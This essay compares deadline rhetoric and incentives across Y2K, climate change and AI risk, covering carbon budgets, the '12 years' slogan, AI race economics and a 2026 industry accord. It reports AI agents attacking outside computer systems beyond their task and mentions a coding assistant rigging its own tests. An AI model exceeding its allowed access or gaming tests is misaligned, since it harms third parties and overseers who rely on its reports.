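The carbon budget sets a total for the world but doesn't divide it among countries. Suppose a rich country has 4% of the world's people and produces 12% of its CO2 emissions, or about 5 billion tonnes a year. If governments divide the remaining 130 billion tonnes by population, the country gets 5.2 billion, enough for about a year at its current rate. If they divide it by current emissions, the country gets 15.6 billion, enough for about three years. If they also count past emissions, the country might have used up its share decades ago.

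There is a serious argument for each method of dividing the carbon budget among countries, and climate science provides no basis for choosing between them. Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own target. A minister can accept the whole carbon budget and still maintain that other countries should make the cuts, whereas a finance director in 1998 knew which payroll system he was responsible for.

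### What an AI developer stands to lose

AI developers fall between these two precedents. They bear some of the harm a misaligned model does, especially when it disappoints paying customers. A coding assistant that rigs its own tests will lose customers, so its maker has good reason to fix it. Other harms fall mainly on outsiders. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the owners of those systems had not chosen to use the agents.

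The gap between private and public harm grows with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that an AI company is worth $1 trillion and is considering a delay of some months for more alignment work. The delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion and destroy the company. The calculation then goes as follows:

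1. For the world, including the company, the delay is worth 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion.
2. For the company, it is worth 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.
3. If the delay costs the company $5 billion in sales, it will delay without anyone asking.
4. If customers would go to a rival in the meantime, the delay might cost it $30 billion. It will then release the model, although the world would have been better off if it had waited.

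Nobody in this example is reckless. Most of the change between steps 3 and 4 comes from competition, and a company that waits can still be harmed by its rivals' accidents. The company's value is also realistic. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

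If all the companies waited together, their customers would have nowhere else to go, and the cost might fall back towards $5 billion. But a company that carried on while the others waited could take their customers, so a joint slowdown needs some way to check that everyone is keeping to it. A company may also race because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals and so ought to stay ahead of them for everyone's sake. Several companies can think this at once.

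### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It announced a "superalignment" team for the work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who now heads alignment science at Anthropic. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

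The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had taken second place to new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it the promised share.

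Competition for computing power was probably not the only cause, since Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But the promise of computing power was easy to break, because OpenAI had made it to itself and did not have to answer to any outsider. A bank that missed its Y2K date would have had to answer to its auditor, its regulator and Visa. The four years would have ended in July 2027, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher that year.

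### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months an AI swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

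Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like employees have, to check its safety work. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, but he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

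Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. His company had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Other responses, which Huamani (2026) collects in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, differed on who should do the checking:

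- Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, agreed with Amodei and had suggested earlier that competitors test each other's models. Rivals understand the technology and have a reason to keep each other honest, though they also have a reason to exaggerate any fault that would delay a competitor.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right. He had already proposed a standards body, paid for by the industry, on the model of the one that oversees American stockbrokers. That body can fine its members and expel them, but only because the law obliges brokers to join.
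- Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, rejected a coordinated slowdown. They thought that each company should look after its own pace.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A slowdown that preserves the companies' current order benefits the leader. That is a good reason to want somebody else to write the rules, but it doesn't make the argument for slowing down wrong, or explain why Altman and Musk agreed when their companies were behind.

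Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities normally treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption before it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is true of his own company's precautions, but a company that acts alone is still at the same disadvantage. Y2K firms never had this difficulty, since they could repair their computers without selling less.

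### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general). The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding", but in Basu's summary, the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

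The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Due by | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
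| End of 2026 | Publish a dated plan for building technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

These are real deadlines, and anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. But they are deadlines for setting up the checks, and Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which is a sensible response to the Hugging Face attack. However, each company writes its own standards, and the auditor may arrive a month before they are ready. By contrast, a Y2K auditor could consult the British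 Standards Institution's four rules and ask to see a clock test.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was voluntary too. The accord vaguely mentions future "laws or regulations", which might worry a company thinking of ignoring it. That threat is not very strong at present, since the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The task force was sterner in October. It told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

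Some legal duties exist outside the accord. A company that sells shares can face legal trouble for misleading investors about its precautions, much as under the SEC's Y2K rule. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company worth a trillion dollars, that is about as weak a deterrent as Visa's £10,000 penalty was for a bank, and the company does not risk losing access to anything it needs.

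In November Amodei proposed a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Unlike a voluntary promise, such a law would bind the company that least wants to slow down, and so keep the others from losing customers to it.

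### Customers, insurers and courts

Zuckerberg and Huang think existing incentives are enough. Zuckerberg says companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Huang says market forces are already at work and no new laws are needed. Insurers could add to this pressure, because a business that uses AI agents may want cover for the agents' actions, and the insurer can charge more for a model with a bad record.

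Amodei partly agrees. He thinks competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

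This argument has some merit. Developers have greatly reduced many of the faults that their customers can see, and OpenAI said that it would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. Customers did not know about the warnings, so they could not have responded to them. Any market pressure on OpenAI to be more cautious came after the incident.

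Liability is limited by what a company can pay. The prospect of paying for a data leak will make a company more careful, but a court cannot collect $10 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. An insurer likewise cannot cover a loss larger than its reserves, and will normally cap its cover well below that. Liability and insurance therefore work best on frequent, moderate harms that somebody can trace to a particular model. They work least well on the catastrophe in the race framing, because insurers would have no long record of claims to set premiums by, and there might be nobody able to sue afterwards.

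## Telling the public how many years are left

When self-interest and the law give too little reason to act, campaigners appeal to the public, often through deadline rhetoric, which turns a risk estimate into a fixed number of years left to act. Climate campaigners have used it for decades, and the history of one of their slogans, "12 years", is unusually easy to follow.

### Where "12 years" came from

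In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*. One of its headline statements was that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three.

One can roughly reproduce the range from the amount of warming and its rate. People had by then caused about 1.0°C of warming, likely between 0.8 and 1.2°C. *IPCC 1.5-Degree C Special Report*, a briefing by the think tank C2ES, puts the rate at about 0.2°C per decade.

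- On the central figures, the last 0.5°C takes 25 years from the end of 2017, which gives about 2042.
- If warming had already reached 1.2°C and was rising by 0.25°C per decade, the last 0.3°C takes 12 years, which gives about 2030.
- If warming was only 0.8°C and rising by 0.2°C per decade, the last 0.7°C takes 35 years, which gives about 2052.

Counted from 2018, the IPCC's range was 12 to 34 years. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "12 years" slogan to the early end of that range.

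The year 2030 also appeared in another IPCC finding. In scenarios that keep warming close to 1.5°C, net CO2 emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050. Here 2030 is a milestone for cutting emissions, not an estimate of when warming will reach 1.5°C, but the shared year makes the two findings easy to confuse.

Within hours of the IPCC report's release, journalists were telling the public how many years were left. Watts's Guardian article of 8 October, *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (2018), opens more carefully than its headline. It says that only a dozen years remain in which to keep warming to 1.5°C, and that every half degree beyond it would significantly worsen droughts, floods and extreme heat. The Guardian's live blog, *IPCC climate change report calls for urgent action* (2018), at one point summarised the news as 12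 years to "avoid catastrophic environmental breakdown". Dengler's article in Discover magazine, *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years*, gives the full range of 2030 to 2052 directly below the headline. Outlets also differed on the number, and Carbon Brief quotes one that gave the world "barely 10 years".

Reporters could do better without taking longer. Chestney and Chung (2018), reporting for Reuters, gave the whole range in their first sentence, along with the condition that warming continues at its current pace. The UN Secretary-General, Guterres (2018), conveyed urgency without giving a number, saying in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report* that "we are running out of time."

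The slogan left out the 22 years of the range after 2030 and the condition that warming continue at its current rate, and it replaced a temperature with a catastrophe. If dates before and after the IPCC's range were about equally likely, the chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030, which campaigners presented as the date of disaster, was at most one in six.

In *Why Protesters Should Be Wary of '12 Years to Climate Breakdown' Rhetoric* (2019), Myles Allen, a climate physicist and a lead author on the IPCC report, objected that the slogan could mean either that chaos would begin in 12 years or that people had 12 years to prevent it. He thought both were misleading. His best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was around 2040. He also worried about what the striking teenagers of 2019 would think in 2030, when another quarter of a degree of warming would not feel like Armageddon to most of them. Halving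 emissions by 2030 means starting immediately, but a person who hears "we have 12 years" may reasonably conclude that there is time to spare.

The early end of the range has turned out to be the better forecast. Human-induced warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030, according to the 2026 estimates. Allen and the other critics were still right about what the IPCC knew in 2018, and about the catastrophe, but anyone who planned for 2042 because it was the central estimate would have been about 12 years too late.

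### The case against deadlines

Asayama and his four co-authors, who work on politics, geography and sociology, see the slogan as the last in a series of translations. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Over the next decades danger became a temperature, the temperature became a carbon budget and the budget became a number of years. The authors understand the appeal, since few people feel anything about a billion tonnes of CO2 and everybody knows what it is like to run out of time. Two research institutes, in Canada and Germany, put clocks online that count down to the exhaustion of the budget second by second. (The seconds are decoration. Uncertainty about other pollutants alone can now move the date by nearly five years.)

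Their most basic objection is that a deadline implies we are safe before it and doomed after it. They expect the effects of climate change to be mostly intermittent, slow and gradual. If so, cutting emissions is worthwhile every day, both before and after the deadline. This seems right, even though parts of the climate system, such as the ice sheets, may have thresholds.

According to the cry-wolf argument, if people expect a catastrophe on a particular date and nothing much happens, they may stop believing climate scientists about anything. There is some evidence that opponents exploit missed dates. The newsletter article quoted at the start of this comparison, which is hostile to both climate and AI warnings, relies almost entirely on them. It is harder to know whether such opponents would have listened to a more careful message, and some would probably have found another reason to dismiss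 it.

Cutting emissions slows the countdown, but Asayama and colleagues think that governments facing a deadline may look for easier ways to gain time. They can let the temperature pass the limit and move the deadline to the day it comes back down. They can also use solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. That could stop warming quickly without removing any CO2, so later generations would have to take the CO2 out of the air or keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely. Asayama and colleagues compare this to a loan, and draw on psychological research in which people who are short of something borrow too much of it.

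They also fear that once a parliament has declared a climate emergency, people other than the campaigners who asked for it may decide what it permits. In the worst case, governments could use the declaration to justify geoengineering or more authoritarian rule. So far this prediction has held up poorly. The British parliament's declaration of May 2019 was a non-binding motion that gave nobody new powers, and a more common complaint about such declarations is that they changed too little.

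Another drawback is that a government which only has to hit an emissions figure by a given year can neglect whether its policy is fair or will last. According to the same paper, alarming deadlines appeal mostly to people who are already worried and put off others, whose support a lasting policy needs.

They conclude that deadline rhetoric is "at once both ineffectual and self-defeating", and that the IPCC should challenge it openly instead of staying silent. But their article begins by crediting the 12-year headlines with sparking widespread calls for radical action. That makes it hard to call the rhetoric ineffectual, even if it is also harmful.

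Two years later Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, extended the argument to the temperature limit and the carbon budget. He sees the limit, the budget and the deadline as metaphors of scarcity, which imply that too little space or time remains. He thinks they favour managers who control the climate over citizens who argue about how to live, and narrow people's attention until they can't imagine life after the "point of no return". He would rather treat climate change as a predicament that people can respond to by reimagining how they live. His criticism is partly right, particularly about life after a missed date. But the budget for 1.5°C really is scarce, and a minister deciding when to close a power station needs someone to provide a quantity and a year.

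### The case for dates

The 12-year headlines were followed by one of the largest waves of climate activism. Asayama and colleagues list school strikes around the world, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience, the Green New Deal proposal in the United States and Britain's emergency declaration. In June 2019 Britain also made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. Nobody can say how much of this is due to the slogan. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC's report, so the slogan cannot have started the strikes, though it may well have helped them spread. Still, two decades of careful statements about temperature had not drawn so many protesters.

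Dates also let the public check whether a government has kept its promise, which is hard to do if it promised only to "limit warming" rather than to halve emissions by 2030. A near date matters because most of the politicians who set targets for 2050 will have retired by then, but many who were in office in 2018 could expect to answer for 2030.

The 12-year deadline had a scientific basis. The IPCC's 2018 carbon budgets for 1.5°C were 580 billion tonnes of CO2 for an even chance and 420 billion for a two-in-three chance. At 42 billion tonnes a year, they would have lasted about 14 and 10 years, and 12 is midway between the two. So a campaigner who said that the world would use up its budget for 1.5°C in about 12 years at current emissions was summarizing the science fairly. This derivation differs from the one that Asayama and colleagues trace.

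The emissions milestone, which campaign groups emphasised at the time, also supports the 2030 date. Climate Action Network's *Overview briefing on the IPCC Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* calls emission cuts before 2030 "decisive", because 1.5°C would be out of reach if governments kept to their existing pledges until then. Total greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 had to be about 50% lower than existing policies implied. According to a summary by the sustainable-finance library Altiorem, the IPCC said that the lower emissions are in 2030, the easier it will be to limit warming to 1.5°C afterwards. This describes a gradual increase in difficulty rather than a cutoff, but it is still a strong reason to act before 2030.

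Most of the defence therefore applies to a narrower claim than the one on the placards, which wrongly presented 2030 as the date the world would end. The narrower claim is that 2030 is a good date for measuring whether governments have cut emissions.

### A deadline that passed

In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement for the UN, and several well-known colleagues published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in the journal *Nature*. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions went on rising or even stayed level after 2020, and they set targets for that year. Three years later the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds looked up how the world had done. These are the targets for which he found comparable figures, in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*:

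| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019, on course for about 28% |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Renovations of every kind covered less than 1.5% in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Climate finance reaches $1 trillion a year | $546 billion in 2018, on course for about $700 billion |
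| Green bonds exceed $810 billion a year | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

None was on course. Yet the main condition, that emissions begin to fall by 2020, was met because the coronavirus had shut down much of the world economy. By mid-June emissions had already returned most of the way to their earlier level. A campaigner who looked only at the headline number could have declared success in a year when almost nothing had improved.

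Reynolds thinks such deadlines do harm. Supporters may despair once a supposed point of no return has passed, opponents use the missed date to attack the advocates, and advocates tend to announce a new deadline. He cites Al Gore's 2006 statement that the world had ten years left before a point of no return.

The world later met Figueres's targets for renewable electricity and electric cars, about three years late. By the energy think tank Ember's count, renewables passed 30% of the world's electricity in 2023. The International Energy Agency put electric cars at 14% of sales in 2022 and 18% in 2023. Anyone who gave up in 2020 because the deadline had passed would have missed some of the fastest progress. Reynolds could write his article only because the essay gave numbers and a year, which a warning like "we are running out of time" does not.

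### What the experiments show

Both sides make testable claims about psychology. An experiment could give one group a deadline ("12 years left"), a second the full range with its condition, and a third the same facts with no date. Researchers would measure how worried people were, whether they thought their actions could help, and what they did. Asayama and colleagues cite no such experiment, and neither does Reynolds. There is little evidence on the question, and most of it is indirect.

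*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers, many of them on health, covering about 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages had a modest effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. This means that a randomly chosen person who had seen such a message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time. The messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the threat, and when they asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. The paper found no conditions in which fear backfired, which counts somewhat against the claim that alarm defeats itself. But the stronger effect for single actions suggests that fear suits a one-time repair like Y2K better than decades of emission cuts.

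The largest climate experiment had less encouraging results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message meant to arouse negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1%. But none of the 11 made people work harder at a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them work less. The effects were small and mostly limited to people who were not sceptical to begin with, which fits the complaint that alarm mainly reaches the already worried. Sharing a frightening post takes little effort, so campaigners may learn little from views and shares about what people will do next.

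Urgent wording may have less effect than either side supposes. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested how readers responded to climate news that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term made little difference to readers' engagement, though "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible.

The psychological research behind the argument about borrowed time comes from a 2012 article by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir. In one of its experiments, students played a quiz game with either plenty of time per round or very little, and some could borrow seconds from later rounds at high interest. Players with little time concentrated harder, but those allowed to borrow borrowed too much and scored lower than equally hurried players who could not. Borrowing seconds in a quiz game is very different from a government's decision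 about geoengineering.

None of these experiments tests the cry-wolf argument. Testing it would require giving people a deadline, waiting until the date had passed, and then measuring whether they believed the next warning, which an ordinary survey experiment cannot do.

### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after about three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

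The next day, Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that several people still working at the companies backed him up. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces the most important reply, a post by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

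Coxon reported a belief that extinction could happen by 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for a period that runs to 2036. Within two days, headlines had combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Chen (2026) has the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, although the text below it correctly quotes Hubinger's "next decade". The title of an Irish Times column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), continues with a question about whether to bother with a pension. The summary of Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, uses the phrase "within the decade", which could mean either date.

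The error is large. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years. If Hubinger does not think the risk is constant, nobody can work out his figure for 2030. A headline could have kept the original estimate, since that of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes the probability, the word "could" and the ten years.

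Coxon told the celebrity news site TMZ's programme on 11 September that he saw a 10% chance of extinction within ten years if AI companies did not get things under control. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) introduces this as Coxon telling us "just how much time we have left", which leaves out both the probability and the condition. Two days earlier, TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) had summarised his message in a CNN interview with Anderson Cooper as being that we need not worry about AI wiping out the world "yet".

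### Gary Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered on 10 September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defends Coxon against people who had lied about his career, and accepts that Coxon truthfully described what many of his colleagues think. But he doubts that people at AI companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field. He thinks somebody has to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He also thinks that ten years of such warnings have made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever somebody says that AI will kill us all.

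The full title of Marcus's article ends "by 2030", and taken literally it denies something that Coxon had not claimed. Of two people who think the chance is small, one could say "it could happen by 2030" and the other "it is not going to happen by 2030". But Marcus's demand for a mechanism is reasonable, and more so when a warning gives a date than when it is general. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) explains why. Dangerous capabilities might exist by 2030, but for extinction by 2030 somebody would also have to deploy them, and they would have to defeat every safeguard and kill everyone in the time left. Each step needs its own argument, and a benchmark trend is only part of the argument for the first step.

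### How a forecast becomes "years left"

People turn at least three different kinds of statement about AI into a countdown, and each loses something different.

- A median forecast. A median of the end of 2027 leaves an even chance that the milestone comes later, perhaps much later. "One year left" drops that half. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* added their note to prevent a similar misreading.
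- An early tail. Hubinger's figure describes an outcome that he may well think improbable, since "more than 10%" is compatible with nearly a 90% chance of survival. "Ten years left" turns the tail into the expectation, just as "12 years" did with the early end of the IPCC's range.
- A conditional warning. Coxon's 10% applied if the companies did not change course. "How much time we have left" removes the condition, and with it the reason for issuing the warning, which was to make them change course.

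People who correct these errors can overcorrect by giving only the median because it sounds more sober, which can mislead as much as giving only the tail. A 10% chance of an irreversible disaster is a good reason to hurry, even though the disaster probably won't happen. Engineers routinely design for the bad tail rather than the median, and the history of the 1.5°C range shows that the early end of a forecast sometimes proves correct.

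### Whether the climate criticisms apply to AI

The best argument against climate deadlines is that they imply a false cliff edge, since climate damage accumulates gradually. The argument is weaker for AI because, according to the race framing, a single failure could be irreversible, so there might really be a cliff. But nobody knows when we would reach it, so a countdown to 2030 overstates how well we know the date, whether or not it misrepresents the danger.

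The cry-wolf problem, however, is worse for AI than for climate. By 2030 people will at least be able to see hotter summers, but if a 10% risk of extinction does not materialise, there will be nothing to see. Suppose somebody gives equal weight to two views, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 and that it has no chance of doing so. If we are all still here in 2031, the weight on the first view should fall from 50% to about 47%. Most newspapers will instead say that the experts were wrong, and people who worry about AI will have to make their case for the 2030s after that coverage.

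Extending the deadline also looks different for AI. Asayama and his co-authors worried that governments would extend the climate deadline instead of solving the problem. Delay is much of what AI campaigners want, because alignment researchers could use the time. The corresponding danger with AI is that companies redefine the milestone, for example by deciding that a model that meets last year's definition of dangerous is less dangerous than that definition implied.

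People with different political aims can quote the same emergency warning. Sanders wants to use the alarm to stop development, while Marcus thinks it has so far helped the companies. Someone else could use it to argue that only one trusted company or government should have the technology.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with a total of 10,800 people, on whether warnings about extinction make people neglect other harms. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about the present harms. This is reassuring, although the experiments measured what people worry about, not what governments spend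 their time on. They also did not compare warnings with and without a date, so they don't show what effect adding "by 2030" has.

### An honest statement

Davila Montenegro proposes giving the public a number and stating whether it comes from a model or from somebody's judgement. This seems better than giving no number, though some people think any number here is dishonest. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most readers, including journalists, take a probability from Anthropic's alignment staff as an expert estimate. But nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right that "10%" looks more solid than it is, but if Hubinger had only written "could", his readers would have had to guess whether he meant one in ten or one in a million. Davila Montenegro applies his proposal to a survey of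 2,778 AI researchers, many of whom gave a meaningful probability to extinction or something equally bad. Their answers show serious concern and disagreement, but they don't measure the risk itself.

One can also treat different events differently. Forecasts of AI capability have a record, if a short one, because people have scored them against what happened. Forecasts of extinction have none. The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 could therefore become a public statement like this:

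Forecasters at one specialist group estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo the best human experts at nearly all mental work before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. These are informed judgements, and other experts expect it to take much longer. Some researchers think that AI this capable could escape human control and kill everyone, but nobody has a tested way to estimate how likely that is.

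The range comes from disagreement within the group, which an average of 50% would hide. Readers can see from the condition about slowing down that people can still change the outcome, and the last sentence separates the catastrophe from the milestone. A journalist with room for only one line can write "AI may outdo top experts before 2028, say forecasters, but it's close to a coin toss", which is not much longer than the headlines about Coxon.

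The statement still doesn't include advice on what to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, makes the same complaint about Coxon's posts. This omission is serious if frightening messages work better when they come with something useful to do. A company director told in 1998 that 18 months were left could order an inventory of his computers the next morning. Most people who read about AI and 2030 can do little more than support a law or write to a politician, and a warning would probably do more good if it named the law.

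## What it costs to miss the deadline

How much a law or repair helps after the deadline depends on how the losses build up. They can start on the deadline and continue until somebody fixes the problem, grow faster the longer the delay lasts, or at some point become total and irreversible.

### Three shapes of loss

In the simplest case, nothing is lost before the deadline, and losses then build up at a steady rate. Suppose a firm's invoicing program fails on 1 January and each day without it costs £20,000. If the repair is ready on the morning of 11 January, the firm has lost £200,000. But each day programmers take off the delay saves £20,000, so the repair is worth as much effort on 2 January as it was in December.

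On a steepening slope, nothing special happens on the date of the deadline. Losses have already begun, and each further delay does more harm than the last. If the harm from warming grew with the square of the temperature rise, for example, going from 1.9 to 2.0°C would do about 26% more harm than going from 1.5 to 1.6°C. Someone who has just missed a target therefore has more reason to hurry.

Finishing late is worth nothing once a point of no return has passed. A vaccine can save a person bitten by a rabid dog, but it almost never works once symptoms have appeared. Symptoms usually take two or three months to appear, but they can take a week or a year, so doctors vaccinate immediately.

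When nobody knows when the point of no return will come, finishing even somewhat earlier lowers the chance of being too late. For example, if it is equally likely to come in any year from 2027 to 2036, finishing a year sooner within that period cuts the chance by 10 percentage points. Amodei can therefore fear an irreversible catastrophe and still hold that the race is not all or nothing.

### What failed at New Year 2000

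Y2K was mostly a step. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) mentions hundreds of reported computer problems, most of which people corrected quickly and none of which caused serious disruption. The committee used sources that it considered reliable, but it could not verify every incident or be sure that the date had caused it. For some of them it recorded how long the trouble lasted:

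| What failed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Chicago's Doppler weather radar | About five minutes |
| All systems at the chocolate maker Godiva, including the tills in its New York shop | Up to three hours |
| The maintenance and materials system at Nigeria's Port Harcourt refinery | Up to three hours |
| The electronic transfer of $50 million in Medicare payments | One day |
| Communications between banks in Sudan | Two days |
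| Breath-testing instruments of the Hong Kong police | Up to ten days |
| Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers | Until 19 January |

The Navajo police dispatched their officers by hand until the servers were working again.

Two of the best-known failures also ended within days. In Britain, about 10,000 card terminals that Racal had made for the bank HSBC began rejecting cards on 28 December, apparently because they checked dates a few days ahead. Shops used paper slips until the terminals started working again on 1 January. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time on 1 January, a Pentagon system that processed spy satellite data failed at a ground station, though the satellites were unaffected. By the Pentagon's account, a backup restored some of the processing within hours, and the full system was back a few days later.

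The committee's list includes no reactor shutdown. Operators at seven American nuclear plants soon fixed minor faults in systems unrelated to safety. The most serious nuclear entry is from Ukraine, where a system failure cut a plant's power output by 45%.

People had feared that failures would set off further failures until power, telephones and banks all stopped together. For that to happen, many systems would have had to fail at once, faster than people could work around them. Far fewer failed than forecasters had predicted. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2 to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%. Many organisations also had extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation, and others turned their clocks back. The closest case to a chain reaction on the list was in Pakistan, where power line failures spread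 from one line to the next. How much the repairs reduced the number of failures is a separate question.

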